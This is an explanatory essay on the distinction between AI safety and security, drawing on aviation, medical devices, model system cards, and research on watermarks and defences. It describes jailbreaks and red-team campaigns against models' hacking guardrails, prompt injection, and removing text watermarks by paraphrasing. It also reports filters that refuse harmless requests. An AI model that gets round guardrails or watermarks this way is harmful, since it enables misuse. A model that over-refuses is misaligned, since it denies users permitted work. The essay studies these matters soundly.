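The problem also arises in translation from English into Chinese. In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese version uses *anquan* for "safe", so the translators needed another word for "secure" and chose *kekao*, which normally means "reliable". Chinese readers can still take *anquan* to include protection from attackers, but the word used for "secure" doesn't carry that meaning.

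These examples show that the terms are ambiguous, but not that the ambiguity has caused a negotiation to fail. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the White House summary listed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems as a goal, which covers both aims. It also recorded American concern about Chinese misuse of AI, a political disagreement that better translation would not have resolved. The ambiguity does not always come from translation, since RAND's English title for a study about making Chinese AI safer uses the term "AI security".

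The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Chinese nuclear specialists have partly solved this problem by using *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security. Even so, the usual Chinese name for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 contained *anquan*. AI negotiators could agree on similar terms or list the risks they mean, such as accidents, theft of model weights and jailbreaks.

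### Aviation and the cockpit door

Qi and colleagues treat aviation as having two systems of governance. Safety officials enforce standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security officials handle passenger screening, cockpit doors and armed officers on board. The United States divided the work further in November 2001, when Congress gave screening to a new Transportation Security Administration and left aircraft safety with the Federal Aviation Administration.

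The cockpit door shows why safety and security specialists need to work together. After the hijackings of 2001, regulators required large airliners to have cockpit doors that intruders couldn't break down. But such a door could also keep the crew out if a pilot collapsed while alone inside, so the designers of the Airbus A320 added an emergency code. When a crew member enters it, a buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then the door unlocks. A hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can cancel the request with a switch that also disables the keypad for five minutes.

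When the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on 24 March 2015, the co-pilot used this protection to lock him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. French investigators concluded in 2016 that the security requirements for the cockpit door had made it impossible to get in before the crash. A captain had done much the same on a Mozambican flight in 2013, killing 33 people.

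Both crashes were deliberate, so one could also call them security failures. The door's designers assumed that the dangerous person would be outside the cockpit and that the person inside could be trusted. Their design worked well under that assumption but made the situation worse when it was false.

An incident on a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 involved no malice. The co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. Spanish investigators found that nobody was in control for about ten minutes, although the autopilot kept the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flying steadily. The captain tried the ordinary door code five times before he entered the emergency one. The co-pilot recovered enough to open the door just before it would have unlocked automatically, and the captain landed in Madrid.

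After the Germanwings crash, the European regulator advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed this advice in 2016, and Lufthansa later dropped the practice. The Spanish investigators asked the regulator to have airlines reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone. Reinforced doors may have prevented an unknown number of hijackings, so this record doesn't show that they are a mistake. It mainly supports the paper's point that a measure meant to improve safety or security needs to be checked for its effect on the other, and that the checks must continue after the measure is in use.

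### Medical devices

Medical devices are the strongest precedent for mentioning security explicitly, because their manufacturers already had a legal duty to consider risk. The quality rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required them to test designs and, where appropriate, carry out a risk analysis. A company making a heart implant would consider the risk of the battery running down or a wire breaking, but it was much less likely to consider that someone might attack the implant by radio.

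In a 2008 laboratory experiment, American researchers used radio equipment to send commands to an implantable defibrillator, a device that restores a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. They could read private data, change the settings and make the device deliver a shock that might itself cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

The FDA issued guidance on cybersecurity in October 2014. It asked manufacturers to identify threats and weaknesses, estimate how likely someone was to exploit them, and describe their defences when applying for permission to sell a device. Qi and colleagues write that this was necessary to ensure that risk assessments considered security, "where previously they were not". This is slightly too strong, because in 2005 the FDA had already told manufacturers of networked devices that their quality duties included dealing with weaknesses in off-the-shelf software. The 2014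 guidance added a request to consider attackers during design and to document the results.

The guidance was not binding, and its visible effect was small. *Cybersecurity features of digital medical devices* (Stern et al., 2019) examined the public summaries of devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. Among devices with software, the share of summaries that mentioned cybersecurity averaged 1.4% in the decade starting in 2002 and rose to 5.5% in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have told the FDA more in confidence, so these figures are a better measure of what doctors and patients could find out than of how secure the devices were.

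In December 2022 Congress made security a legal requirement for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including those that outsiders report. They must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and they must provide updates, urgently if a weakness is critical. They must also list the device's software components, so that hospitals can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their devices. Since October 2023 the FDA has been prepared to turn away applications that lack this material.

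The FDA's detailed guidance, revised in 2025, treats security risk assessment and safety risk assessment as separate processes. For security, manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data are a poor guide to attacks, as the paper also argues. If an attack could injure a patient, the results also go into the safety assessment.

It is harder to say whether the law has protected anyone. It covers only devices that manufacturers submitted after 29 March 2023, and hospitals keep equipment for many years. The US Government Accountability Office also reported in 2023 that, on the available data, attackers had not commonly exploited weaknesses in medical devices. With so few known attacks, a decline would be hard to detect.

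One could object that the word "security" made little difference. The FDA had considered cybersecurity part of the existing duty for years, and the change in 2022 was that Congress gave it the power to reject applications. Devices had also become more connected, so the problem had grown. Still, a general duty to manage risk had left manufacturers free to overlook attackers, and the FDA could enforce a specific list more easily than a general principle. The history suggests that governments should name security and say what evidence they want.

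### Where the comparison weakens

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that people might reject such analogies because AI differs so much from other industries. They reply that government agencies are drawing on these industries anyway. NIST, for example, advises people who manage AI safety to take cues from transportation and healthcare. That is a reason the precedents matter to policy, but it isn't evidence that AI is similar enough to these industries for the analogies to hold.

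The most important difference is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The maker of an insulin pump tells the FDA what the pump is for, and the pump can hurt someone mainly by giving too much or too little insulin. Nuclear engineers can trace which pump and valve failures would release radiation. A language model may write a school essay in one conversation and computer code for a hospital in the next, and the same answer about chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. This is one reason to doubt, as Gutfraind and Bier did, that anyone can list a model's failures in advance.

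AI also lacks a settled record of failures. Aviation investigators have decades of crashes to learn from, and most aircraft of the same type behave alike. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a record of last year's failures may describe a system few people still use.

Some measures from the older industries don't depend on a fixed use or a long record. An AI developer can invite outsiders to report weaknesses, list the software and data a product relies on, and state which attackers it has prepared for. The duty to supply updates is harder to transfer. It works only if the manufacturer can still reach the device, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't repair or recall the copies people have downloaded.

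## Which confusions does the paper warn against?

Qi and colleagues describe four mistakes people make when they conflate safety and security or consider only one of them. The paper gives little evidence of how common these mistakes are, but readers can check much of its reasoning against results AI developers have published since 2024.

### Assuming that "AI safety" includes security

In the paper's scenario, academics call for regulation of "AI safety". They mean both preventing accidents and resisting attackers, but they don't say so. The legislators are used to fields that treat the two separately, so they assume the academics mean accidents and write a rule that covers only those. The title of the rule uses the words the academics asked for, so they may not notice that the rule leaves out security.

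If a rule requires developers to show that a model refuses to help with weapons, a developer could comply by testing a few thousand plainly worded requests, without testing any jailbreaks.

A gap like this could also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court might hold a company liable if it released a model with no guardrails and someone was harmed. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, the court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for resisting such attacks. They offer these only as possibilities because they consider AI liability a murky area of law.

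The paper recommends naming both aims in any rule or plan. This takes only a sentence or two, so it is worth doing even if the misunderstanding is rare. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't name an AI law that lost its security provisions this way. The history of medical devices comes closest, but the gap there arose from a general duty to manage risk, not from a misunderstanding of the word "safety".

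Some governments were already using "safety" more broadly than the legislators in the scenario. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the participating governments issued a declaration on the "safety risks" of the most advanced AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, these risks included misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. Their report also has "AI Safety" in its title, and its chapter on risks begins with malicious use.

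The word "cybersecurity" is also ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues list cyberattacks under malicious use, and they highlight recent evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools to attack others. Under the paper's definitions, these attacks are mostly a safety problem because they harm people and computers outside the AI system. Stealing the AI model's weights would be a security problem. A legislator hearing about "cybersecurity risks" might pass a rule on AI-assisted hacking and believe that it also protected the models. The paper's advice to spell out the aim therefore applies to security terms as much as to the word "safety".

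### Writing off refusal training because jailbreaks work

Qi and colleagues think that refusal training clearly reduces accidental harm, even though it is not robust enough against attackers. When researchers publish a jailbreak, some people conclude that this training was worthless, but they are applying a result about adversaries to everyone else.

Many people who make harmful requests aren't trying to get around a model's safeguards. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may ask a chatbot how to lose weight dangerously fast. If the model declines and suggests where to find help, it may protect that person, even if an expert could have forced it to answer.

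In their case study of malicious use, Qi and colleagues point out that a determined criminal will look for a way around a refusal, so the developer also has to defend the guardrail.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used similar reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote that the model's abilities would be valuable to people who could profit from cyberattacks, and that it expected these people to be motivated to get past the guardrails.

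Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains both kinds of test. A system card is a developer's report on a model and its test results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different guardrails.

| Test | Guardrails in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests on 16 subjects, in seven languages | Training only | 94.67% of responses harmless |
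| Plain harmful requests about child safety | Training only | 99.90% of responses harmless |
| Conversations about child safety in which a simulated user pushes towards harm | Training only | Appropriate behaviour throughout in 84% |
| Automated attacks using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Training and filters | Useful information for 2 of the 200 |

With only its training to rely on, the model gave a harmless response to nearly 95% of the plain requests. Anthropic graded strictly, so not all of the other responses were dangerous. Some that it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

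In the conversations, another AI model played the user, with a persona, goal and tactics that Anthropic's specialists had written. The fall from 99.90% to 84% suggests that persistence matters, even when the user is not a skilled attacker. But the effect of persistence is probably smaller than this fall, because a conversation gives the model several chances to go wrong and Anthropic graded the conversations by a different standard. The 84% also has a margin of error of six percentage points.

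The 200 queries came from Gray Swan, one of three outside organisations that attacked Fable 5.1's guardrails against hacking. Both successes were on dual-use queries, which could help either defenders or attackers. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one, but only with the help of a less capable model. The third firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

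We can learn little about refusal training from these three results, because the filters were also on. For hacking, Anthropic uses one filter that monitors the model's internal signals and passes suspicious traffic to a second, which helps decide whether to block it. The low success rate may be mostly due to these filters. The table also doesn't show that the model resists professional attackers better than it resists a pushy user, since the subjects and the guardrails were different.

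The June tests of Fable 5 allow a better comparison, because attackers of different skill tested guardrails on the same subject. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, so the model's resistance to those 30 techniques did not mean that specialists would make no progress.

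Together, the results support the paper's advice to judge refusal training separately for ordinary use and for attacks. They don't show how much harm the training prevents. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give the same requests to a copy of the model without the training, but its published comparison includes only other models that had the training.

### Dismissing jailbreaks because the answers are poor

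Critics of jailbreak research sometimes note that when people asked a jailbroken model how to build a bomb, its answers were inappropriate but also naive and impractical. These critics concluded that jailbreaks posed no practical danger.

Qi and colleagues accept that the danger from such answers was moderate, but they argue that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure whatever the model then says. A bank whose vault could be opened with a paper clip would need a new lock even if the vault were empty. They add that researchers can study how people attack and defend guardrails without waiting for a dangerous model, and that what they learn will help protect more powerful ones.

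One can object that a breach without harm is not much of a risk, because it adds nothing to the total in the standard calculation of risk, however often it happens. A team that treats every jailbreak as an emergency will also have less time for the few that could help someone attack a hospital.

In July 2026, Anthropic turned this objection into a rule. With several partner companies, it had been drafting a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on four things:

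- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, which Anthropic labels "Informational". The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

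This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. But the Log4Shell example also supports the paper's argument, because it shows that a jailbreak's severity can change while the technique stays the same. In that example the score fell because other tools improved, but it could also rise if a developer put a much more capable model behind the same guardrail. A score of 0 therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular time.

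The paper gives no evidence that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. There is a little evidence from Anthropic, which described Fable 5's filters as an extension of those it had been running on earlier models.

The quality of the answers has changed more since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra guardrails because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

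The change is easier to measure in hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. With the guardrails off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so an attack on a real user would have been harder.

Some answers are still poor. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with Mythos 5.2. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

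Guardrails now also control who gets a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's announcement of 9 November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong guardrails for hacking and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser guardrails. Someone who jailbroke a chatbot in 2023 might have got a useless bomb recipe, but someone who completely defeated Fable 5.2's hacking guardrails would gain abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for organisations it has checked.

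Few jailbreaks would achieve that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. So the integrity of a guardrail is partly a matter of degree, which the paper doesn't make clear when it describes jailbreaks as security failures.

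A dispute in June 2026 showed how much these differences can matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company disagreed with the government and described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

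The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested less capable models, many could find the same flaws, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak would therefore rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale, a conclusion in which the company had an obvious interest. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the guardrails and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

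Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Because of a low-harm breach, ordinary users went almost three weeks without Fable 5 and then had more requests refused. Qi and colleagues are right that a developer should count such a breach as a failure and learn from it. But how urgently anyone should act on it depends on what an attacker gains from the breach, and the paper offers no way to measure that.

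### Letting one aim crowd out the other

The paper warns that an organisation that thinks mainly about attackers may reject a cheap measure because a determined adversary could get past it, even if the measure would prevent many accidents. It also warns that an organisation that thinks mainly about accidents may overlook how an adversary could use its system to do harm on a large scale. Similar mistakes occur in debates about labelling AI-generated content.

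Anthropic's system card contains a good example of a measure that takes little effort. On its public website, the company gives the model a system prompt, a set of written instructions that applies to every conversation and includes some about safety. With these instructions, the share of harmful responses to plain harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. In the conversations about child safety, the share in which the model behaved appropriately rose from 84% to 100%. The model also refused more harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but only 0.34% of them, up from none.

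A security specialist could point out that an attacker can avoid these instructions by connecting to the model through the company's service for programmers, which doesn't add them. That is a reason to have other guardrails as well, but the instructions are still worth keeping because they reduce harmful responses more than tenfold for people who use the website and ask plainly.

The paper uses a word count as evidence of the opposite mistake, neglecting attackers. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in reference to the security of AI. They concluded that such reports seldom give a systematic account of a model's weaknesses under attack.

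The conclusion may be right, but the count proves very little. It covers one report, although the authors criticise several. The search would also miss a long discussion of attackers that used words such as "adversarial", "red-teaming" or "jailbreak". And if the developer uses "safety" to include resistance to attack, as many researchers do, the count reflects the developer's choice of words and not what it tested. Qi and colleagues warn against this sort of ambiguity elsewhere in the paper.

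Someone counting words in the September 2026 system card might easily confuse safety with security in two chapters. The chapter called "Agentic safety" includes nine pages on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The paper classifies prompt injection as a security problem. Most of the chapter called "Cyber" covers how well the model can attack other people's software and how the filters limit this, which is largely a safety matter under the paper's definitions.

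A reader learns more by checking which attacks a developer tested, who carried them out, which guardrails were on and how often the attacks succeeded. Anthropic reports all of this in some detail for jailbreaks related to hacking. The September card was not an exception, since Mowshowitz's outline of the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has much the same headings, including one for prompt injection. But both cards come from a single developer, so they can't show that the whole industry has improved since 2023.

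The September card's table of contents also has no heading for two security problems on the paper's list, the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data. Anthropic deals with some security matters in other documents. When it launched Fable 5, for example, it announced filters to detect distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own model.

In other cases the company has decided there is nothing to protect. The paper lists system prompts among the secrets that attackers try to extract, but Anthropic publishes its own and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them. A developer whose system prompt contained private data would have to protect it.

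## When do safety and security conflict?

Qi and colleagues discuss two ways safety and security can conflict. Sometimes a measure helps ordinary users but fails against attackers, and people disagree about whether it works. Other times, making a system harder to attack makes it worse at its normal tasks.

Qi and colleagues give the labelling of AI-generated content as an example of a measure that helps only ordinary users. Labelling appears on both of the paper's lists of problems. They call detection that withstands attackers "an exceedingly hard problem". They think policymakers write rules suited to the safety aim of informing people and then expect those rules to solve the security problem too.

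### How a text watermark works

A reader can delete any label attached to text, so developers use watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks at random among the likely ones.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to leave a trace in these choices. Before each token, the program uses the preceding text to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the green tokens' scores so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step, so a reader notices nothing odd, but anyone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens.

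If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human writer will use green tokens about half the time by chance. The detector measures how far a passage departs from that:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and z is the excess of green tokens in standard deviations. A detector that flags every passage with z above 4 will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages.

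Without a watermark, a 200-token passage would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The detector flags a passage of this length if it has at least 129. Suppose the watermark makes the model choose a green token 75% of the time, and someone replaces tokens at random places without knowing the lists. If each list depends on the token before, every replacement also changes the list for the next token, so a token keeps its extra chance of being green only if neither it nor the one before it is replaced.

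| Passage of 200 tokens | Green tokens on average | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | 0 | Almost never |
| Watermarked and unchanged | 150 | 7.1 | Almost always |
| Watermarked, one token in five replaced | 132 | 4.5 | Usually |
| Watermarked, three tokens in five replaced | 108 | 1.1 | Almost never |

A watermark is easier to detect in longer passages and harder to detect in passages that leave the model little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice of the next word. Computer code also leaves the model few free choices.

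Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses a secret key and the last few words, in place of a random number, to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". It doesn't favour a list of words. Someone with the key can check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced. Google DeepMind tested its method on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no significant difference in how users rated the answers.

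### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a website republishes an AI-written article unchanged. The watermark stays in the text, and an editor with access to the detector can find out where the article probably came from. The watermark is useful as a safety measure, even if the detector misses some articles. But a propagandist who rewrites the article first will get past the detector, so the watermark fails as a security measure. Anthropic accepts both points and expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it.

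A better watermark might seem to be the answer, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that there is a limit. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as small edits. They showed that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker meets two conditions:

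- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, in sufficient number, can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

Under these conditions, an attacker can almost always get a version without the watermark that is at least as good as the original, even if the developer keeps the key secret and the attacker doesn't know which kind of watermark it is. The new version doesn't have to mean the same thing. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay would accept a different essay that would get the same grade.

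The proof depends on the two conditions, which may not always hold. Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to meet as models improve, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than writing one. They also tested the idea on three published text watermarks. The average detection scores all fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and GPT-4, used as a judge, only slightly favored the original texts. The researchers think weak watermarks can still be useful, for example to keep AI-generated text out of training data and make cheating less convenient.

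Tests in 2026 found much the same weakness, even with ordinary paraphrasing:

| Source | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) | A new watermark on two models, after a small open model had paraphrased the texts | The detector caught 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from the other |
| *PASA* (2026) | A new watermark based on meaning, after a program had replaced some of the words | The detector caught 93%, against 73.5% for the green-list method |
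| *VOW* (2026) | Several watermarks, after paraphrasing by models including GPT-5.6 Luna | None remained reliably detectable |

The newer watermark designs are clearly better at surviving changes to individual words. *PASA* also reports the best results under paraphrasing among the methods it compared, but it used DIPPER, an older paraphrasing program. A watermark that survives DIPPER may not survive paraphrasing by a current model.

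SynthID did worst in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), where 58 of 59 detected texts lost their watermark after paraphrasing. This is weak evidence about Google's or Anthropic's own systems, because the paper tested a version from a public toolkit that had detected only 20% of the texts before anyone changed them. More worryingly for courts and universities, that version also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts.

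A watermark that rewriting can remove helps attackers only if people misread its absence. If an editor treats a missing watermark as proof that a person wrote an article, anyone who has removed one gains credibility. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns against this inference, since text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated may no longer carry a detectable mark.

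### What the European Union's labelling rules promise

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be "robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Developers who don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

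The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's web page on the code, but the law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has now been formally recognised as adequate. Around 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed by August.

The code generally asks for pictures, sound and documents to be marked in two ways, with a signed note in the file's metadata and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata, and very short text is exempt. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major developers.

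The code treats ordinary changes and attacks differently, much as Qi and colleagues would want. Developers promise that their marking will survive ordinary changes, such as cropping a picture or printing and scanning a page. For attacks, they promise to assess how well the marking resists copying, removal and tampering, and they decide which threats are plausible. The code sets no minimum detection rate for either. Developers may use their own tests until recognised ones exist, and they don't have to bring in outside experts to attack the marking.

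Surprisingly, the code's list of ordinary changes includes paraphrasing and repeated translation. Read literally, this commits developers to a level of robustness that none of the watermarks tested in *VOW* achieved. The commitment applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and elsewhere the code says that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable. But a legislator who read only the heading "Robustness" could easily believe the problem was solved.

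The EU AI Act's transparency rules mainly offer ordinary users a way to know when content is AI-generated. In a July 2026 press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, the European Commission wrote that the duties would help people recognise such content and reduce the risk of deception. The Act also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to label them visibly, with some exceptions for text that an editor has reviewed. Honest publishers will comply, but publishers who want to deceive people have a reason not to label their content.

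For plain text, even the promise to ordinary users is only partly kept. Readers can't see a watermark, and in early December 2026 Anthropic offered its text detector only to selected organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Everyone else depends on these organisations, or on a platform that chooses to display the result. In an article that Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge similarly says that developers will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible.

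### When resisting attacks costs accuracy

With watermarks, the developer can help ordinary users without making anything easier for attackers. The choice is harder with adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it, because this tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation in 2018. In a simplified example of it, software tells cats from dogs using two kinds of clue. The first is ear shape, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. An adversary can't change it without making the picture look different to a person. The second is a set of 1,000 faint patterns in the fur. Each pattern gives the right answer only 55% of the time, but if the patterns are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time.

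Ordinary training leads the software to rely on the fur, because that minimises the average loss. If an adversary slightly alters every faint pattern in the fur, so that each is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, the majority vote of those patterns is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

| What the software relies on | Right on ordinary pictures | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fur patterns | 99.9% | About 0.1% |
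| Ear shape | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training, which aims to reduce the worst-case loss, pushes the software to rely on the ears. This raises accuracy by almost 95 percentage points under attack and lowers it by about five on ordinary pictures. As with the two guardrails compared earlier, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many attacks there are. It probably isn't worthwhile for an app that sorts holiday photos.

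Mazda Moayeri and colleagues also found in 2022 that image classifiers with adversarial training tended to rely more on backgrounds than classifiers without it. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them will do worse on a picture of a cow on a beach. In the paper's terms, this is a safety problem because nobody has tampered with the picture, but it arises from a measure meant to improve security.

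Both results are about image classifiers and are several years old. They show that a conflict can occur, and the simplified example shows why it is unavoidable for some kinds of data. They don't show that every defence creates this conflict. Adversarial logit pairing, the broken defence that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, made a classifier's answers steadier when pictures changed naturally. The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. If the ears in the example were right 99.8% of the time, relying on them would reduce accuracy very little.

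Language model developers face a similar problem for a different reason. Their filters have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look very similar, so a stricter filter usually blocks more of both. Anthropic's extra filter for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests, but the safety instructions on its website caused very few extra refusals. Developers can't know in advance whether a safeguard will block many harmless requests, so they need to measure its effect on both harmful and harmless ones.

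### Defences that raise other risks

Developers usually test a defence only against the risk it is meant to reduce. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined what else changes. They compared 32 language models with a defence to the same models without it, using nine measures of risk in three groups:

- **Safety:** producing toxic text, obeying harmful instructions, and refusing harmless requests.
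- **Fairness:** failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering questions based on them.
- **Privacy:** misjudging what is private, answering direct requests for private information, and revealing email addresses from the training data.

The researchers built 18 of the defended models by applying six defences to each of three base models. Other teams had released the remaining 14. Each defence changed the model itself, so the study doesn't cover filters. For each measure, Meng and colleagues ran the defended and undefended versions five times with matching random settings and checked whether the difference was statistically significant. They excluded comparisons in which the initial risk was so low that a tiny change would look large, which left 166 comparisons.

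| Models | Purpose of the defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 built for the study | Safety | 9 | 17 |
| | Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| | Privacy | 11 | 12 |
| 14 released by other teams | All three | 41 | 8 |

Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change. The risk rose in 83, half of all comparisons, and fell in 45. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce only about eight significant results.

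One defence, meant to make a small Llama model forget private information, also raised the share of harmful instructions the model followed from 37% to 50%. Another privacy defence on the same model reduced this risk slightly. The effect also varied between models, so developers have to test for side effects on their own systems.

Any further training might have caused such changes. To check, Meng and colleagues took four of the cases in which a risk had risen and instead trained the base models on school mathematics problems for a similar number of steps. The risk fell in two cases, and in the other two it rose much less than it had with the defence.

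The study's categories differ from those in the safety and security paper. Qi and colleagues largely leave fairness aside, and they would class the extraction of email addresses as a security issue, while Meng and colleagues class it as privacy. Most of the 166 comparisons therefore don't measure conflict between safety and security, so 77.1% is not the rate at which the two conflict.

A few comparisons show how safety defences affected security, measured by the successful extraction of email addresses. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced extraction by 13% to 29% in the three models built for the study. Safe Unlearning, which tries to erase harmful knowledge, increased it by 13% in one of those models and by 4% in another, and left it almost unchanged in the third. In a Mistral model that another team had released with Safe Unlearning,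 extraction rose by 60%. In this small sample, safety training could help or harm security, depending on the method.

The result for that Mistral model also depended on the kind of test. When the researchers asked it directly for private information, it did no worse than before. Only the extraction attack revealed the increase. A team that relied on direct questions would have concluded that the defence had no effect on privacy.

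The evidence is limited because the models were small by current standards, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and automated judges did most of the scoring. Running the same model five times also doesn't show whether training it again would give the same result. But at least some of the conflicts look avoidable. Meng and colleagues found 52 to 165 units inside a model that affected the risk the defence targeted and another risk in opposite directions. When they kept those units' settings fixed during training, the defence still met its target, and the unwanted increase in the other risk shrank by 35% to 100% in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the other risk fell below its original level.

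### Openness and secrecy

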